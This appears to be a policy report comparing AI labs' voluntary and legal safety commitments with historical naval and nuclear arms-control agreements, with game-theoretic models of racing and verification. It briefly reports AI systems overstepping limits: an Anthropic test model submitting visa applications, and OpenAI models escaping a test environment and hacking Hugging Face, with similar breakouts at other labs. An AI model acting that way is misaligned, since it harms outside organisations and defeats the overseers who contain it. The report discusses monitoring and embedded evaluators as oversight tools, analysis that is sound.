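These dates make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on December 30, give it little access, and still meet the deadline. Each company's auditors report to its own board, so rivals may learn only that an audit has taken place.

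Trump called the accord "morally binding". His administration set up a task force to oversee it, which first acted after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not accept late incident reports, weak fixes or attempts to avoid blame. But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting that week, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Companies may still heed the warning, because the government is a large customer and could regulate them later.

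The possibility of regulation also gave the companies a reason to sign. On the day of the ceremony, Trump said that he would not support restrictions on AI. Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", whereas David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If Sacks's view prevails, the companies will have avoided stricter rules in exchange for accepting an auditor and some committee meetings.

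### Whether cost or visibility better explains which promises companies kept

A company might break a promise because keeping it is expensive or because nobody can see whether the company has kept it. The following table sorts seven of the 2023 promises by cost and visibility. The scores come from Wang and colleagues, but the choice of promises and the ratings of cost and visibility are this report's rough judgements.

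| Promise | Cost | Can outsiders check it? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | Low | Yes | 100% |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | Low | Yes | 100% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | Moderate | Yes | 84% of companies' possible points, where relevant |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Low | Yes | 34% |
| Share safety information with other companies | Low | Rarely | 56% |
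| Protect model weights | High | Rarely | 17% |
| Share safety information with the government | Low | Rarely | 13% |

The four promises that outsiders can check average 80%, and the other three average 28%. Cost makes less difference, with the five cheaper promises averaging 61% and the two more expensive ones 50%.

This comparison cannot show that visibility caused companies to keep their promises. It covers only seven promises, and choosing different ones could change the averages. The larger problem is that Wang and colleagues gave points only for published evidence. A company that protected its model weights well but published no evidence of it would have scored zero on that promise, so the method lowers the scores of promises that are hard to see.

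This problem cannot explain why half of the 16 companies scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws. These rewards cost little, and a company has to advertise them or nobody will claim them. But they also invite strangers to find embarrassing faults. In contrast, every company published a report on what a model can do, which is close to advertising. Whether a promise helps to sell the product may therefore matter as much as its cost or visibility.

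The Seoul commitments also suggest that making compliance visible is not enough to ensure it. Two-fifths of the signatories had not published a framework nine months after the deadline, even though a framework costs little to write and anyone can see whether a company has published one. The companies that did publish were often vague about the expensive measures.

When a promise becomes expensive enough to keep, its visibility may affect only how a company abandons it. OpenAI quietly withheld computing power it had promised to its Superalignment team, whereas Anthropic had to announce and defend its decision to drop its public promise to pause. Visibility seems to explain better than cost whether companies kept their cheap and moderately expensive promises, but cost probably matters more for the most expensive ones.

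### A Californian bill that most large developers opposed

If developers resist safety measures only because their rivals might not adopt them, they should welcome a law that binds everyone. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, tested this. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't.

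OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. In a letter that August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that it would slow innovation and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He wanted federal regulation of frontier AI rather than a patchwork of state laws. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that leaving California would not exempt a company, because the bill applied to any developer doing business there.

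Wiener's reply implies that the bill would have barely changed OpenAI's position relative to its main rivals, since they all sold their models in California. Kwon's objections mostly concerned absolute cost and which government should write the rules. Following 50 different state laws costs a developer more than following a single federal law, even if all its competitors must follow the same state laws.

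Meta, which released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, argued instead that the bill would discourage such releases by making developers responsible for what other people did with their models. OpenAI and Google could watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but Meta could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. The same rule would therefore have cost Meta more, so its opposition is weaker evidence of whether it would accept an equal cost.

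Anthropic became more favorable to the bill after legislators amended it. In July 2024 the company asked for major changes. It opposed a new agency to oversee frontier models and state enforcement of safety standards before any harm had occurred. It preferred to let companies choose their own precautions and hold them liable if a catastrophe followed. Legislators then dropped the agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, although he was not certain.

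These amendments hardly changed which frontier developers the bill covered, so relative cost cannot explain why Anthropic changed its mind. They reduced the absolute burden and the power of regulators whose judgement Anthropic did not trust. Musk, who owned a competing developer, also supported the bill, which suggests that support depends on a developer's attitude to regulation as well as on its costs.

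Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A law that exempts small developers spares them a fixed cost they may be unable to afford, but it also lets them compete with larger developers without paying that cost.

### Europe's code of practice

When the European Union published its Code of Practice for developers of powerful AI models in July 2025, its AI Act already imposed duties on them. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the act. A company that refuses to sign must still comply and show it another way, and fines under the act can reach 3% of its worldwide turnover.

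The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last of these applies only to the most powerful models and asks for risk assessments, security measures and reports of serious incidents. Five developers' positions on the code and on SB 1047 compare as follows:

| Developer | SB 1047 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Signed |
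| Google | Opposed | Signed, with reservations |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused |
| xAI | Musk supported it | Signed only the safety and security chapter |

OpenAI and Google thus accepted in Europe many of the kinds of duty they had opposed in California. They could influence SB 1047 while it was still a bill, but the AI Act was already law, so refusing to sign the code would not have freed them from the Act. Signing therefore does not mean that they thought the duties would cost little, and it is much weaker evidence of a company's willingness to bear a cost than supporting a new law would be.

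Some objections to the code had little to do with safety. xAI accepted the safety chapter but called the copyright rules an overreach and said other parts would harm innovation. Google worried that the code might slow approvals, expose trade secrets and depart from existing copyright law. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. When a law combines several kinds of rules, a company may reject all of it even if it would accept the safety measures on their own.

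### SB 53 and the laws that copied it

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while giving the government power to check their claims. SB 53 turned part of the Seoul pledge into a legal duty but let companies decide most of what their frameworks contain.

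The new law was much less strict than SB 1047. It requires no yearly outside audit and creates no new liability for catastrophes. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had weakened the law after the technology industry lobbied them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

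Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, partly because it thought that without such a law, developers of increasingly powerful models might have a growing incentive to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. Many developers already published safety frameworks, and the law would prevent them from gaining an advantage by stopping.

OpenAI opposed the law. In August 2025, again citing concerns about duplication, it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code or made a safety agreement with the federal government. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it.

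New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, met a similar response. Hochul first negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support for the act, while also asking for a federal law. But a political group partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was already campaigning against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores. Brockman donated personally, not on OpenAI's behalf, but his donation is a reason to look beyond official statements. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since passed a similar law.

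All these American proposals aimed to bind every large frontier developer, so they differed more in the size of the cost than in how they divided it. Developers opposed the demanding bill more strongly than the light ones, which fits the view that absolute cost and liability matter even when rivals face the same rule. But other things changed between 2024 and 2025. Several developers had already published the frameworks that SB 53 requires, so complying cost them less, and they may have preferred a mild state law to a harsher one later.

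### Why OpenAI asked for a stricter law

OpenAI changed its position in August 2026, after two of its models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident, although SB 53 did not require it to. It then became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or testing and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

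The hack may have convinced OpenAI that the danger was greater than it had thought, which would make the same rule worth more to it. The hack also lowered OpenAI's added cost of complying, because the company was already rewriting its safety rules and adding monitoring. A legal duty to monitor would therefore require little more of OpenAI, while a rival that had not yet done this work would have to start paying for it.

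Suppose monitoring costs each of two labs 5, and lab A has already decided to pay for it after an accident. Without a law, only A pays. A law would make lab B pay too, which removes A's disadvantage at no extra cost to A. A will support the law even if it cares only about its own profits and opposed the same law a year earlier. OpenAI's rivals may not have been as far behind as B, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days and had their own reasons to improve their monitoring.

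## How rival states divided the cost of arms limits

Nobody can fine rival states for breaking an arms agreement the way a government can fine a company that stops paying for a safety measure while its rivals go on paying. An arms agreement therefore lasts only if each state thinks keeping it is in its own interest. States also start with forces of different sizes and kinds, so the same limit rarely burdens two of them equally.

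### The naval ratio of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships against one another. According to a U.S. Navy history, President Woodrow Wilson proposed more than 50 additional first-line ships, which would have taken the American fleet past the British one. His successor, Warren Harding, called a conference in Washington, where five countries signed a treaty in February 1922. It limited capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that formed the core of every large navy. The United States and the British Empire were allowed 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, while France and Italy were allowed 175,000 each, according to the text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1924).

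*Washington Naval Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, reports that when the talks began, Japan's capital ship fleet was 55% the size of the American fleet and its gross domestic product was 18% of the American figure. The agreed ratio of 60% was slightly above Japan's starting share and far above what it could have kept in an open race. If both countries had spent the same fraction of their income on warships, Japan could have afforded less than a fifth as many.

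Japan had asked for 70%. Its naval planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 70%, the American fleet would have been 1.43 times the size of Japan's, but at 60% it was 1.67 times. A gap of only ten percentage points could therefore look to them like the difference between safety and defeat.

Other kinds of concessions helped win Japan's consent. According to the history website Weapons and Warfare, the United States gave up its right to fortify Guam, from which its fleet could have threatened Japan, in return for Japan's acceptance of the ratio. Without a strong base nearby, the larger American fleet would have had to fight thousands of miles from home. The negotiators also bargained over individual ships. The blog Naval Gazing (2018) describes a deal in which the three countries agreed to scrap more of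 their older ships so that Japan could keep its new battleship Mutsu, the United States could finish two ships that were over 90% complete, and Britain could build two new ones.

The treaty provided for no inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) found from government records that the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship before long, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open. The limits held for more than a decade and saved money on large warships, although the powers kept arming in other ways. In 1930 they also promised not to start any replacement capital ships between 1931 and 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

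In December 1934 Japan, which was by then demanding the same ceiling as Britain and the United States, gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. The limits lapsed two years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute Japan's departure to political change. The timing supports them, because the ratio that held Japan to 60% of the British and American ceilings for capital ships had not changed since 1922, but the Japanese army had seized Manchuria in 1931 and defenders of the treaties had lost influence. Still, the ratio gave the treaties' opponents a grievance that anyone could understand. A government that wanted to save money and avoid a race with a richer country could accept 60% more easily than one that expected to fight that country.

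### The test moratorium and the test ban

A halt to nuclear testing can burden rivals unequally, even though every country gives up the same activity. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. They relied on matching declarations, without a treaty or inspections. The United States had by then carried out more than twice as many tests as the Soviet Union, so the halt preserved an American lead in knowledge.

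At the end of 1959 the United States announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the testing halt, although it would give notice before testing again. France, which had never promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union resumed testing and set off dozens of explosions in about two months, including the largest in history. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks but did not begin a large atmospheric series until the following April. The Soviet Union had evidently prepared its series during the halt. Its rivals could detect a large explosion but could not see the preparations, much as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot see what a rival has developed but not yet deployed.

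The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 gave the United States and the Soviet Union their first real push towards nuclear arms control, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The United States made this commitment first and could easily reverse it. Two months later the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

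The treaty did not ban underground tests because the parties could not agree on how to verify such a ban. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Americans reduced their demand to seven visits a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three and regarded compulsory visits as espionage.

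Both superpowers then moved their programmes underground and carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing. The ban did little to slow their military progress and spared their own citizens a great deal of radioactive fallout. Both kept to it even though France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere for years. The moratorium, which had required much more of them, lasted less than three years.

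### SALT I and the demand for equal numbers

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, with two agreements that divided the burden differently. One set equal ceilings on defences against missiles, at two sites per country with 100 interceptors each. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles for five years at unequal levels. The Department of State (1972), in its explanation of the agreements to President Richard Nixon, gave these figures:

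| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
| Submarine-launched missiles, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine-launched missiles, highest level allowed | 710 | 950 |

A country could add sea-based launchers beyond its starting level only by retiring an equal number of older launchers. The totals therefore stayed at 1,710 for the United States and about 2,358 for the Soviet Union, which was allowed 38% more.

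The United States could accept this partly because it was ahead in two areas the agreement left out. As the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains, the agreement ignored bombers and did not limit warheads, so both sides could put several warheads on each missile. A Minuteman III missile carried three, and the United States could install it in an existing silo without adding a launcher.

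The freeze also stopped very little that the United States had planned to do. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, states that the country had no plans for more land-based launchers, while the Soviet Union was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year. At 12 to 16 launchers per submarine, the Soviet Union was adding roughly 100 to 140 launchers annually. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* records a later meeting at which Nixon asked whether the agreement was keeping the country from doing anything it should be doing. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the most senior military officer, answered no. The Soviet Union had the higher ceiling but gave up more, compared with what each side would probably have built.

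Critics rejected this comparison. According to an analysis in the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), an American research group, the agreement's defenders compared its limits with the forces they presumed would exist in the future and deliberately ignored those that existed when the talks began. Because Soviet construction had continued during the negotiations, measuring from the start of the talks made the result look worse for the United States.

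The defenders were right about the immediate decision, because refusing to sign would not have removed any Soviet missiles. But nobody could know what would have happened without an agreement. Even according to the briefing notes, the Soviet Union might not have intended to build more missiles than it already had. If so, the freeze required neither side to give up much and achieved little.

Senator Henry Jackson demanded that any later treaty give the United States limits no lower than the Soviet Union's. The Nixon administration supported him, according to a Baltimore Sun editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), and the Senate adopted his amendment by 56 votes to 35 (Voteview, *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*). Congress approved the temporary agreement, but *The Aftermath of SALT*, an article critical of it, reported that enough senators would vote against a permanent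 treaty on such unfavourable terms to block it. This fits Fearon's argument that parties bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer.

In November 1974 the two governments agreed to the equal limits Jackson had sought. Each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, including at most 1,320 with multiple warheads, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*. The treaty they signed in 1979 would have lowered the ceiling to 2,250 in 1981. At signing, the United States declared 2,283 launchers and bombers and the Soviet Union 2,504, so the United States would have had to remove 33 and the Soviet Union 254.

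Even these numbers were equal only for the weapons they covered. The legal scholars Firmage and Henry pointed out that the 1974 framework left out American forces in Europe that could strike the Soviet heartland, as well as British and French nuclear forces. Including them would have raised the Western total. The Soviet Union had pressed to count the American forces but accepted a total without them.

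Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, yet both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A limit can last without legal force as long as each side can see the other's launchers and prefers the limit to an arms race.

### Unequal cuts in the INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, NATO decided in 1979 to deploy new American missiles there while negotiating limits. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed that both sides give up such missiles entirely. The Soviet Union would have had to destroy weapons it already had in exchange for an American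 promise not to deploy any, and it refused.

It accepted zero in 1987, after the American missiles had arrived. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The inspection history published by the Federation of American Scientists breaks down the Soviet total as follows:

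| Soviet missile | Number destroyed |
|---|---|
| SS-12 | 718 |
| SS-20 | 654 |
| SS-23 | 239 |
| SS-4 | 149 |
| SSC-X-4 | 80 |
| SS-5 | 6 |

The size of the imbalance depends on what is counted. The Soviet Union gave up 2.2 times as many missiles as the United States and 2.9 times as many launchers (825 to 289, according to International Information Programs, a US government information service). If every SS-20 carried its full load of warheads and every other missile carried one, the ratio of warheads was 3.7 to 1.

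These ratios don't measure how much the missiles mattered to each side. An SS-20 could not reach the American mainland, whereas an American Pershing II in West Germany could hit Soviet territory within minutes. Removing the Pershings therefore freed the Soviet Union from a danger that the United States had never faced from the SS-20s. The Soviet Union also gave up 155 SS-4s and SS-5s, which dated from around 1960. It may have thought the bargain was a good one even though it destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Mikhail Gorbachev's wish to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West also made the terms easier to accept.

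Inspectors checked the destruction on site, for the first time in any arms agreement between the two countries. In three years the Americans carried out more than 400 inspections and the Soviets more than 230. Inspections continued until 2001. The United States accused Russia of violating the treaty from at least 2013 and withdrew in 2019, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. The end of inspections may have made cheating easier, but by then Russia also faced neighbours with missiles that the treaty did not restrict.

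### Equal cuts, equal ceilings and frozen ratios

These agreements used different standards of equality. An equal cut removes the same number of weapons from each side. An equal ceiling gives both the same maximum. A frozen ratio preserves their relative strength, either by stopping construction, as in SALT I, or by cutting both forces by the same percentage. Applied to the 1972 totals, the three standards give very different results:

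| Rule | US launchers left | Soviet launchers left | Soviet launchers per US launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, as in SALT I | 1,710 | 2,358 | 1.38 |
| Both cut 20% | 1,368 | 1,886 | 1.38 |
| Both cut 300 | 1,410 | 2,058 | 1.46 |
| Both limited to 1,710 | 1,710 | 1,710 | 1.00 |

Cutting the same number of launchers from each side increases the larger side's proportional advantage, even though it sounds fair. An equal ceiling at the smaller side's level makes the larger side do all the cutting, 648 launchers in this case. A frozen ratio preserves both sides' relative positions, but the weaker side has to formally accept its inferiority. The weaker side will therefore tend to ask for equal ceilings, and the stronger side for a freeze.

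The United States had 846 INF missiles and the Soviet Union had 1,846. If each side had destroyed 846, the United States would have had none left and the Soviet Union 1,000. If each had destroyed half, they would have kept 423 and 923. An equal percentage cut and an equal ceiling give the same result only at zero, where both sides lose 100% and keep nothing. Because the limit was zero, the negotiators did not have to agree on how many SS-20s a Pershing was worth, as they would have for almost any other number.

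Coe and Vaynman note, however, that a complete ban needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons, because a few hidden weapons change the balance much more when the other side has none. The superpowers could tolerate this risk in 1987 because they still had thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a hidden SS-20 would have violated the treaty without providing a decisive advantage.

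The naval ratio and the SALT I freeze were closer to neutral than the INF Treaty was. Yet Japan long resented the naval ratio, and the US Senate long resented the freeze, while the INF Treaty removed a whole class of missiles and lasted more than 30 years. The end of the Cold War explains much of the treaty's success, so these three cases cannot prove that neutrality is unimportant. But they show that states sometimes accept a heavily unequal burden when they like the position they end up in.

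### Why inspection can prevent agreement

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely agree to limit arms when arming is so expensive. Two states that both arm often end up poorer but about as strong relative to each other as before, so both should prefer a deal. A state could remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but Coe and Vaynman argue that those inspectors would also learn things that would help the rival win a war, such as where bases are weak or stocks are low.

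In their model, state A watches state B, which may secretly arm. A deal creates a surplus S, because the two avoid the costs of arming and conflict, and A can use that surplus to reward B for complying. In each period, secret arming costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, B gains G compared with what it would get after A caught it. A detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ, and a successful one becomes obvious. Leaving out the small discount for waiting one period, A can keep B honest if

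$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \lambda G - k$$

The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and λ is 10%. B then complies if A has at least a 44% chance of detecting an attempt in each period. If B could arm a little faster, raising λ to 12%, A would need a 57% chance.

If A can reach the required 44% with spies and satellites alone, the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, without inspections. Otherwise B has to open its territory to inspectors. This works only if A would still rather keep the deal than exploit what inspections reveal at 44%. If A would be tempted to exploit that information once inspections reached 35%, no level of openness satisfies both states, and they keep arming even though a deal would leave both better off.

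Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The sites they most wanted to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces, and the office that had hidden the weapons also protected him, so inspections could expose his security arrangements. The United States was supporting plots against him at the time, and its intelligence service had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

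### How well this explains the agreements

The argument does well at explaining which weapons states agreed to limit:

| Agreement | What rivals could see without inspectors | On-site inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Battleships under construction | None |
| Test moratorium | Large explosions, but not preparations | None |
| Partial Test Ban | Explosions above ground and under water | None |
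| SALT I | Missile silos and submarines | None |
| INF Treaty | Too little, because the missiles were mobile | More than 600 in three years |

At the time of the naval treaty, the powers also discussed limits on armies and aircraft but agreed on none. A factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers, so only inspections could have given much assurance that states were keeping to a limit. Britain feared that inspections would expose what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The Americans worried about what Japanese inspectors would learn of their defences in the Philippines.

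The INF negotiators dealt with the same problem by narrowing the inspections. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American stealth and radar technology. A more modest plan concentrated on one missile factory on each side. At the Soviet factory, the banned SS-20 shared its first stage with a missile that remained legal, so American engineers developed a sensor that could distinguish the two without revealing the legal missile's design.

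Coe and Vaynman's comparison for SALT I is less convincing. The United States proposed a similar freeze in 1964, and the talks failed. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to satellites, which let each side count the other's launchers from space. But a freeze in 1964 would have locked the Soviet Union into a much smaller force than the United States had, while by 1972 the Soviet Union had more launchers. Monitoring and the terms for the Soviet Union had both improved, so comparing the two cases cannot separate their effects.

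Coe and Vaynman also note that their results depend only on whether a deal creates a surplus, not on how the states divide it. Their model therefore does little to explain Jackson's demand for equal numbers or Japan's resentment of the 5:3 ratio. They report that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all arming over two centuries, but this figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the arming resulted from fear of inspection.

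Historians have offered other motives for signing. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that governments seek advantage from these agreements as well as disarmament and stability, and that Nixon's government pursued several of these aims at once in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, sees arms control as one way the superpowers contained challenges to their joint dominance. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state that wants superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply, so such motives alone cannot explain why deals are rare. That seems right but incomplete, because if both sides want superiority, no division of the weapons will satisfy both, however good the monitoring.

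In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) likewise treats adversaries' willingness to negotiate as a separate question that comes before enforcement. Japan's withdrawal supports this order. In 1934 other governments could still count Japan's battleships, but the Japanese government no longer wanted the limit.

### How far the cases apply to companies

The leading AI companies resemble the naval and nuclear powers in some ways. They are few, and they start from unequal positions. A company in the lead has the same reason to favour a freeze as a country with the larger force, and a follower has the same reason to ask for an equal ceiling as a country with the smaller one.

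The weapons were much easier to count than software. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar power, because a warship is large and nobody could mistake it for a civilian product. AI models are more like cyber weapons, or the aircraft factories of the 1920s, because the same model can serve both ordinary customers and dangerous purposes. A developer can also change a model in weeks, whereas a battleship took years. By the formula above, faster change requires better monitoring. Companies have one advantage over states, because a government or auditor can inspect rival companies without passing on their secrets. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor for states too, but Iraq's experience shows why a state might not trust one.

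The largest difference between arms limits and AI safety measures is probably financial. An arms limit usually saves a government money, because it no longer has to pay for weapons that its rival would have matched. The government mainly gives up security or relative strength. A company that accepts a costly safety measure, however, may lose revenue even if every rival does the same. The naval treaty and SALT I show that rivals can agree to stop spending, but they are weak evidence that companies would accept an expensive common rule, because it is harder to agree to spend more or earn less.

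States also shifted their efforts to whatever a treaty left out, moving from battleships to other arms and from launchers to warheads. Gan's model predicts a similar shift by labs that must spend more on safety but may still choose their own speed. A broader limit is harder to get around but requires giving up more. Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers between the wars could have made a limit on mechanised armies easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. No government would have accepted such a ban. For AI, too, a ban on every large training run would be easier to check than a ban on dangerous ones, but developers would have to give up many harmless and profitable models.

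## Hidden violations and rivals the rule does not cover

A rule that imposes the same cost on every developer it covers can still put those that comply at a disadvantage, because a rival may only pretend to comply or may not be covered. In the earlier example of labs A and B, each lab expects 45 if both adopt a safety measure. If B secretly skips it, B expects 63 and A only 22, just as if there were no rule.

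Leaders of AI companies have pointed to this difficulty. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

### Waiting for the other side to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these two remarks. In its model, two firms develop the same dangerous technology, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm continues, both risk a disaster that would end all profits. Only developing the technology is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely profit from using it.

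A firm whose rival has stopped compares the gain from going further with the risk. If another month of development would raise its profits by 5%, it continues if the risk of losing everything is 3% but stops if the risk is 7%. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the gain, because the first to stop there knows that its rival will notice, make the same comparison and stop too.

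If a firm finds out only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the rival falls behind in the meantime and still faces the danger the firm is creating. Each firm therefore wants the other to stop first. This makes the situation a war of attrition, a contest in which holding out harms both sides but the side that gives in first does worse.

One of the paper's examples shows how much is at stake. If its unit of time is a year, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 50% a year from its own progress and shrinks at a rate of 25% from its rival's, and a year of racing carries a 63% risk of disaster. Its formulas give these values, in multiples of a firm's current yearly profit:

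| What happens | Average delay of one year | Average delay of one month |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 | 10 |
| The rival has stopped, and the firm stops when it finds out | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| The firm stops first, and the rival stops when it finds out | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| Both race forever | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Stopping first is much better for a firm than racing forever, but stopping second is better still, so each firm has a reason to hold out for a while. With a detection delay of one month, the second firm to stop gains only about 0.5 more than the first, while each further month of racing together lowers each firm's payoff by about 0.6, so neither will hold out for long. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when detection is fast enough, the firms overshoot the stopping point by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay, or faster.

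If detection is too slow, stopping first is no longer worthwhile, and both firms may race until there is a disaster. In this example, stopping first remains worthwhile unless detection takes more than 15 years on average. Slow detection alone is therefore a smaller obstacle than it seems, at least when racing is this dangerous and each firm knows the other is rational.

Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. With an average delay of two years, the example gives three outcomes:

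- If each firm sees less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop, neither ever stops.
- Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together at an agreed time, but they may also race forever.
- Above 17%, racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50%, two willing firms would do so at most 4.4% of the time.

A modest improvement in detection could undo an agreement to stop, even if a larger improvement would protect it. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If it takes three years on average to learn whether a rival has stopped, waiting for proof is so dangerous that both firms may prefer to stop on an agreed date. If it takes one year, each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes six months, a firm can risk stopping first, because a willing rival will soon follow.

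The exact percentages depend on the chosen inputs. Real developers can also restart after a pause, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the threat of restarting could help firms stop earlier or keep a race going longer.

### What outsiders can observe

How soon a rival would notice cheating depends on what the rule limits. According to GovAI's September 2026 study *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, outside experts have mostly tested models through external interfaces shortly before release. A developer could pass all of these tests while breaking a rule about how it trains its models or uses them internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

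People who work inside a company can see much more:

| What a rule might limit | What rivals and the public can see | What outside evaluators have seen or will see |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Scores of released models, and whatever the developer reports | METR saw results for Anthropic's unreleased models |
| Computing power | Little, because developers treat it as a commercial secret | METR saw data on Anthropic's training compute |
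| Training runs | Runs and delays that the developer announces | METR will examine one large run at OpenAI |
| Internal use of models | Published reports and incidents that become known | Apollo Research will examine it at OpenAI |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a developer, with access similar to an employee's. Amodei called them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

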